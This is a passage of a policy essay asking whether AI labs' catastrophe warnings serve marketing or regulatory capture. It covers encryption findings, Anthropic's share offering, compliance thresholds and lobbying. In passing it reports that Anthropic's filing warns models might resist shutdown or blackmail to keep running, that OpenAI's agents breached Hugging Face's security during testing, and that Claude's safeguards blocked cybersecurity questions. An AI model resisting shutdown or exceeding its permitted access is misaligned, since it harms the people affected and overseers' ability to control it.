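Restricting a model can only delay the spread of its capabilities, however. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that advances in models anyone can download had already made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos.

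### The flaws in encryption, December 2026

Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

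Governments can check the claim, but the public has to trust what they say about it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC is a more credible source than Anthropic because it has no AI models to sell.

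Whitehouse also said there was no immediate threat and people should not worry about their bank accounts. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses. The NCSC kept its timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that uses different mathematics and should resist quantum computers. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection.

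The companies had an excellent opportunity to sell AI by frightening people, and they didn't take it. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and told the public that there was no immediate danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs and the government working together to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

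Anthropic had been similarly restrained a few days earlier, when it published a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the newer encryption and said the attack was impractical. Outsiders agreed. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would fall well short of what the attack requires.

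If alarm and reassurance both count as advertising, that explanation fits anything a company might say, so it can't help us decide which statements to believe. This is true even if, as a critic could argue, announcing a historic discovery calmly is the best advertisement of all.

The companies are also acting on their claim by speeding up their own move to the newer encryption. They had planned to take several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. But their statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Opponents of a slowdown make the same argument about AI research in general.

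### Customers and recruits

Warnings do not seem to have made the public like AI. In a March 2026 NBC poll, 57% of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Pew Research Center has found more concern than excitement about it. Fast Company argues that chief executives are damaging their own brands with such warnings, and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on the harm it might do.

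These polls are weaker evidence against the advertising argument than they seem. People also associate AI with job losses, cheating and heavy energy use, so we can't attribute their dislike to talk of catastrophe. People also buy products they dislike. In Quinnipiac's surveys, opinions of AI worsened even as use increased, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. A warning about hacking could put off the public and still attract a bank's security department.

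Warnings might also help with recruitment, since some engineers want to work on the most powerful technology available and others want to make it safe. But high pay also attracts engineers, which makes the effect of warnings very hard to detect. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements offering about $400,000 for entry-level jobs, and says that top engineers attract offers in the tens or hundreds of millions. People who believe the warnings may also resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September.

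### Anthropic's share offering

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. Many people thought the timing was no coincidence. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) says that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Mint's *AI doomsaying* adds that AI companies had few examples of immediate business returns to show investors, and that frightening stories attract more attention than cheerful ones. OpenAI has since postponed its own offering.

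The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because a company that warns often will have done so shortly before any share sale. Amodei also published warnings in January and June, and he had been working on AI risk for a decade.

Karpf makes a better argument from the same dates. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". This criticizes Amodei's priorities, and it can be right even if all his warnings are sincere. Amodei's answer is that the money makes it easier for Anthropic to be careful. On the day trading began, he promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Anthropic has also committed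 to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it will need to keep growing to pay for them.

Anthropic's warnings did not frighten investors away. The company raised $81.3 billion in its offering, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, or $85.7 billion counting the extra shares SpaceX sold on top of its main offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 announced eight days earlier. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others. When trading opened, its value reached roughly the $2 trillion that people had been discussing in early October.

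Neither the $81.3 billion nor the fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion shows what effect the warnings had, though supporters of the advertising argument could cite the first figure and their opponents the second. Investors could also see that Anthropic had taken in almost $17 billion in three months, which is a good reason to buy shares whether or not its chief executive is worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted the money for the wider investment boom, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about catastrophe.

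Better evidence may come now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. If warnings raise the company's value, its shares should tend to do better than those of similar companies on days it issues one.

### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running, and that AI which helps to build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. The risk section takes up nearly a third of the 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also covers more ordinary concerns, including Amodei's reputation.

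We can't infer much from the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the second-longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology nobody expects to cause human extinction.

Anthropic would have had to disclose these dangers even if Amodei had never written an essay. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to the investment. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the company leaves out an important fact that it had to disclose. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because an extra paragraph costs almost nothing and an omission could cost billions if the danger materialises.

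Product-liability law encourages warnings too. A manufacturer that fails to warn customers about a foreseeable danger may have to pay for the resulting injuries, and a clear warning can help its defence. Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to AI software, which gives a cautious company another reason to warn.

A sincere company and a cynical one would therefore file much the same list, so we learn little from it about what Anthropic believes. We can also explain the list without assuming that it is marketing.

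The marketing is elsewhere in the filing, in a letter to prospective shareholders. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders as saying they started Anthropic "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with those dangers. This is very close to the pitch Ng describes, in which a company warns of a danger and then offers itself as the saviour.

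### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A warning could also help a company by changing the subject. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September that talk of unproven threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position. She said it draws attention away from the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the use of AI in war, where "these systems are already used to kill people".

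Military use is her strongest example, because the deaths are happening now. Hacking incidents are a poor example, since Amodei built his case for a slowdown around the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also raised the danger of government surveillance in its share filing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent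 across topics. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later studies they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The P-values are adjusted for the testing of many hypotheses at once. A value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

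| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
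| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one meets the standard. The single decrease just misses it and did not reappear in the third and largest study. People in that study also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants read only five items on one occasion, and many critics are more worried about governments, which have limited time and money. A minister who spends a year on extinction may neglect discrimination without caring about it any less. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise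 and regulators' attention.

Kayser-Bril offers some evidence about governments, citing American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that discuss AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement that AI executives had signed that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

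This shows that the executives' message reached the top of European politics, but not that it displaced other concerns. ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime, giving politicians a separate reason to reconsider AI. The European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules against discrimination and other present harms. To show that the warnings distracted politicians, critics would need to find a law, budget or investigation aimed at such harms that politicians dropped or weakened because they were worried about extinction.

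## Do safety rules keep out smaller rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's warnings can work without impressing customers or investors, as long as they frighten lawmakers into passing rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

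### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as shut out newcomers. A few firms that each stand to gain millions are more likely to hire lobbyists than the many customers who each lose a few dollars. In a standard example, the board regulating American airlines approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall columnist Erick Erickson.

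A respectable ally can help an industry get a rule it would profit from. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because Sunday drinkers had to buy from them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the big developers to the bootleggers. It adds that such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. Yandle's theory helps to explain how a law gets passed, but it doesn't show whether the moral case for the law is right.

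Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a large firm can make something for $6 and its smaller rivals can make it for $10. Competition among the rivals keeps the price at $10, so the large firm earns $4 on each sale. A new rule adds $1 to the large firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. The price rises to $13, and the large firm, which now spends $7, earns $6 on each sale. Its total profit rises unless its sales fall by a third or more. But if the rule exempts the smaller firms, the price stays at $10 and the large firm earns only $3 on each sale.

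An annual compliance bill doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so it protects a large firm only if it drives small firms out of business or discourages new ones from starting.

For Sacks's charge against Anthropic to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Safety rules cost small developers much more, relative to their size, than large ones.
2. The rules that Anthropic wants would apply to small developers.
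3. Without those rules, small developers would take business from Anthropic.
4. Anthropic wants the rules for that reason.

Sacks's argument depends on the claim about motive, because he accuses Anthropic of having a strategy. The R Street Institute's argument could be right even if that claim is false, since rules can shut out competitors whatever their supporters intended.

### A bill that doesn't shrink with the company

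Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is the same however many customers a company has, because someone has to read the statute and write the risk assessment. Suppose this costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 1% for one that takes in $500 million, and 50% for one that takes in $10 million. The last company would probably close. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks making the same point about Amodei's November 2026 plan. He said these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models.

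The $5 million figure is invented, and the real one could be much higher. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an outside evaluator. A smaller developer with fewer models would need much less evaluation, but even a tenth of that, $20 million a year, would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

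Waiting for approval can also hurt smaller developers. In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulator that tested models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A startup with one model and a year's cash might not survive a long wait. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. Restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they aren't a very close comparison, because opening one costs much less than training a frontier model.

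Erickson thinks that lawsuits would be fairer than audits. An audit costs a startup about as much as it costs Anthropic, he argues, while liability grows with what a product does. He is right about the costs, and he finds it telling that Amodei's September essay asked for audits without mentioning product liability. But a startup worth $10 million can't pay for a billion-dollar cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. (Erickson also discloses that he had Anthropic's own Claude write nearly all of the column, including its conclusion that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture.)

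### Where the exemptions begin

An exemption for small firms changes these figures a great deal. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the $10 million company pays nothing. A company just above the threshold then pays the largest share, 1% of its revenue. That is still 100 times the share that the $50 billion company pays, but it is unlikely to put a company out of business.

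The two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both have exemptions like this. They measure a model's size by its training computation, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model and telling the state about serious incidents.

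New York's legislature first set its threshold at $100 million of spending on computing power. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to replace that threshold with California's revenue figure. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Amodei cites both laws as examples of how to spare smaller companies.

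Congress has similar proposals to consider. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that sorts developers into two tiers and gives the smaller ones fewer duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's main duties largely mirror those in the state laws. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower computing threshold and recommended that federal rules cover developers that exceed both that and a financial threshold.

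| Law or proposal | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue for the full duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue for the full duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the full duties, $50 million for the lighter ones |
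| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

Sacks's objection in November 2026 was mostly to Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷, so the threshold is about 100 times too low to pick out the frontier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks also said that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model of that size (trains it a little further for its own purposes) "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes this remark and concludes that Anthropic wants to eliminate competitors.

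This objection is right that the computing threshold is low. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But the objection leaves out the money test. Under Anthropic's framework, a startup with $20 million in revenue is exempt however large its model is, unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill Anthropic has been circulating in Congress as putting the framework's ideas into legal form. Sacks's warning about small startups would be right if the bill dropped the money test or set its dollar thresholds much lower.

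Sacks has a better argument about the future. On 17 October he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If the AI market keeps growing, many more companies will pass $500 million. Congress may also change the figures before it passes anything. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), McGuireWoods expects that draft to affect only a few leading developers, but advises smaller ones to keep watching it. Anthropic itself says that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a test based on a model's capabilities might then make sense. Such a test could cover small companies, and probably should if their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

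Anthropic has raised its proposed revenue threshold, which helps small firms. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* puts the threshold in an earlier proposal at about $100 million, a fifth of the current one. Anthropic could also raise its computing threshold to 10²⁶, the level California uses. With the financial test still in place, this would exempt very few companies, so it would do little harm to safety. If Anthropic refused, Sacks would have better evidence than he has now.

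### Who could still be hurt?

A company just below the size at which extra rules apply has a reason to stop growing. French firms face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many of them stop at 49. For an AI company approaching $500 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance cost is probably too small to matter, because AI companies that do well often double in size within a year. A $50 million cost would matter, and the best way to keep it from discouraging growth is to phase in the duties.

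A duty to stop a dangerous model is manageable for Anthropic but close to impossible for an open-weight developer, however large or well funded. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can fix or withdraw a dangerous model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, other people have copies and can strip out the safeguards. The American Conservative asks whether open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, since these models may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. It also gives a good example of what we would lose without them. When Hugging Face was investigating how OpenAI's agents had attacked it, Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity, so the company used an open model called GLM.

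But the rule burdens open-weight developers more because their models are harder to control, so the extra burden is poor evidence of capture. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill whose full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. One early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open models, but called it awful because a regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any model, whatever officials decide. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but this is much harder to write into law than to say.

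Sacks also worries about ordinary businesses, and he says Amodei's plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models they are now building. Whether he is right depends on how a law combines its computing and revenue tests. California counts all of a company's revenue, so a large bank passes the $500 million test and is exempt only because it has not trained a model above the state's computing threshold. Anthropic's computing threshold is ten times lower, but its revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so the bank is exempt because it makes its money from banking. A law that combined Anthropic's computing threshold with California's revenue test might cover the bank if it fine-tuned a large open-weight model.

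Lawmakers can prevent this by counting only the computation a company does itself. Under the European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. A typical bank's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that.

A company can also be exempt from a law and still have to follow it because its customers insist. Frazier reports that startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Baker Botts advises companies that buy AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, and expects these practices to shape future contracts. A hospital that gets a long safety report from OpenAI may well ask a ten-person startup for one too, and the startup may lose the sale if it refuses.

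### Training already costs a fortune

Even if a rule applied to a small developer, it could only keep out a company that could otherwise compete. Amodei says that powerful AI naturally concentrates economic power because it takes so much computing power to train and run. Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour each and runs them at 40% of their top speed. The table compares the cost of one training run, excluding staff, data and failed experiments, with our $5 million compliance bill.

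| Training computation | Rough cost of one run | $5 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | $14 million | 36% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10²⁷ operations | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

Newer chips would make all three runs cheaper. At the frontier, compliance costs very little compared with training, and no developer that can raise $1.4 billion will give up over another $5 million. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the cost of compliance could easily determine whether the project goes ahead. So Sacks is right that the level of the computing threshold matters, at least for companies that no money test exempts.

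Sacks himself has given a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs a barrier. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier", and said that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. If so, they have little reason to put political effort into holding back startups that can't catch them. The R Street Institute sees much more competition, saying that the lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. If that is right, an established company has much more reason to want protection from newcomers.

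Both views could be partly right. Sacks has argued that small, specialised models can put pressure on the big providers by being cheaper and faster, and they can do this without reaching the frontier. A model that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't need to be able to prove theorems. But few of the firms making such models come close to the thresholds in the table of laws and proposals above.

Another version of the charge is unaffected by the exemptions, because Anthropic's strongest competitors are large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and every one of these laws would cover them. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and pays for outside evaluation. A law that made everyone do the same would cost it little and could cost some of its rivals a lot, which is the strategy Salop and Scheffman described. OhmyNews notes that Amodei's November essay came soon after Google released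 Gemini 4, which some reviewers rated above Claude.

A company that sincerely believed in expensive precautions would also ask for this law, because without it the company would lose business to rivals that took fewer precautions.

### What happened in other industries

The best measurements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with few allowances for small ones. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to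 drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimate that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

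The GDPR's effects are good evidence that a well-meant rule can hurt small firms, but poor evidence that large firms plot to bring such rules about, because Google and Facebook lobbied to weaken the law and gained market share from it anyway. The GDPR also lacked the kind of exemption that SB 53 has, so it suggests what might happen if Congress removed the thresholds. But AI startups could lose cautious customers even if the law exempts them, since websites preferred large suppliers under the GDPR.

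Meat inspection is a better example of an industry getting what it wanted. *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's packing plants, appalled the American public in 1906, and within months Congress passed a federal inspection law. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* points out that the big packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because European countries were restricting American meat and inspection helped the packers sell there again. In 1906 they mainly fought over who would pay for it. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay, but they got the Treasury to keep paying. The economist Patrick Newman concludes that the big packers kept their publicly funded inspectors and extended the rules to smaller competitors.

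The packers' story fits Stigler's theory well, but it also shows that a company can want regulation because its customers don't trust it. The packers needed someone else to say the meat was clean. AI companies may also need outsiders to vouch for their products, since Amodei describes the public's dislike of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Public funding also spared small packers the inspectors' fees. Congress could likewise pay for AI evaluations, which would lower the barrier to entry and stop developers from paying the people who judge them. Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

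The tobacco industry fits Yandle's theory even more closely. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had both backed the idea for years. Rival cigarette makers called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They argued that limits on advertising would make it very hard to win smokers away from Marlboro, which already had around 40% of the American market. The law also required companies to get the agency's permission to sell new products.

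The rivals had a fair point about competition, but cigarettes were deadly regardless of who supported the bill. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 12% in 2022, but it had already been falling for decades, so we can't credit the law with much of the decline. The health campaigners had to decide whether a law that might help Marlboro would also save lives. People who take AI risk seriously have to make the same kind of judgment about a bill that Anthropic supports.

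### Crying "capture" to avoid regulation

A company that would lose money from a rule can accuse the rule's supporters of regulatory capture, and some people call this reverse regulatory capture. The accusation is attractive because it lets a business that wants no rules at all present itself as the defender of small firms. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an official, and venture capitalists make their money from startups. Erickson thinks the competitor most exposed to Anthropic's proposals is Meta, a large company that by his figures made more than $60 billion in profit last year. The accusation could still be true, but it deserves the same skepticism as Amodei's warnings because self-interest could motivate both.

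Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the charge in October 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework mostly support his claim.

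Some of the angriest critics of Anthropic's bill think it requires too little of the big developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let evaluators register without meeting any licensing standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This would also be capture in Stigler's sense, because the industry would be getting weak oversight of itself. But if Bullock is right, the audits would probably be too cheap to keep startups out. The bill could still be both burdensome and ineffective, but critics would have to show where the extra cost came from.

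One way to test a complaint about capture is to ask whether the critic would accept the rule with a higher threshold. Sacks passed this test in October, when he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He did less well in August, when he objected to any agency that tests and approves models before release, arguing that the queue would slow American companies down and China would win (remarks collected in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Exempting startups would not answer that objection, because it is mainly about how fast the big developers can go.

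## What have the companies actually lobbied for?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Five weeks later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system.

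The two positions were consistent, though they looked hypocritical. Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than any on the market, and he objected to European rules that might have covered what OpenAI was already selling. Someone who sincerely thought future models dangerous and current ones fairly harmless would have done the same, and OpenAI's founders said that month that this was their view. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether Altman was sincere, but it is a reason to ask whether each law a company supports would require the company to do anything differently.

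Other companies besides OpenAI also lobbied over the EU's AI Act. One policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for its stricter rules. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

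### The state bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. It would have applied to all the leading American companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle risks to national security. That is a reasonable view about who should write the rules, but Congress was nowhere near writing any, so in practice OpenAI preferred having no rules to having the ones in the bill.

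Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of them, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. Amodei has since explained the company's caution by saying that laws written too early could impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In 2025 he therefore wanted laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators could target the risks once they were clearer. Opponents of all AI regulation often make the same argument against early laws, but Amodei followed through on his case for later ones by asking for binding rules in June 2026.

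Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025, and also supported New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 mostly requires Anthropic to do things it was already doing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. The law may not strictly bind Anthropic even to those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the company wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one "for real".

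OpenAI was less supportive of SB 53 at the time, and asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the state's requirements by following federal or European commitments instead. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's political operation, now lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported. The company also backed SB 315 in Illinois, which would have disclosure and reporting rules like those in the other two states but would add to OpenAI's duties by requiring outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support for the bill pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company.

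In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in capabilities. Only one of the four, SB 1119, is clearly aimed at products like OpenAI's own. It would require risk assessments, audits and parental controls for chatbots that children use as companions, and OpenAI had already built some such protections into ChatGPT. SB 813 would set up a way to approve independent assessors of AI companies, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. These may all be good bills, and audits are not worth much if nobody checks the auditors, but OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing them.

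Lehane also asked for a rule that would have applied to OpenAI in July. It would require a company to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the company's model breached that organisation's security during testing and accessed its confidential data. OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened once it found out, so the rule would mainly stop other companies from keeping quiet.

### One national rulebook

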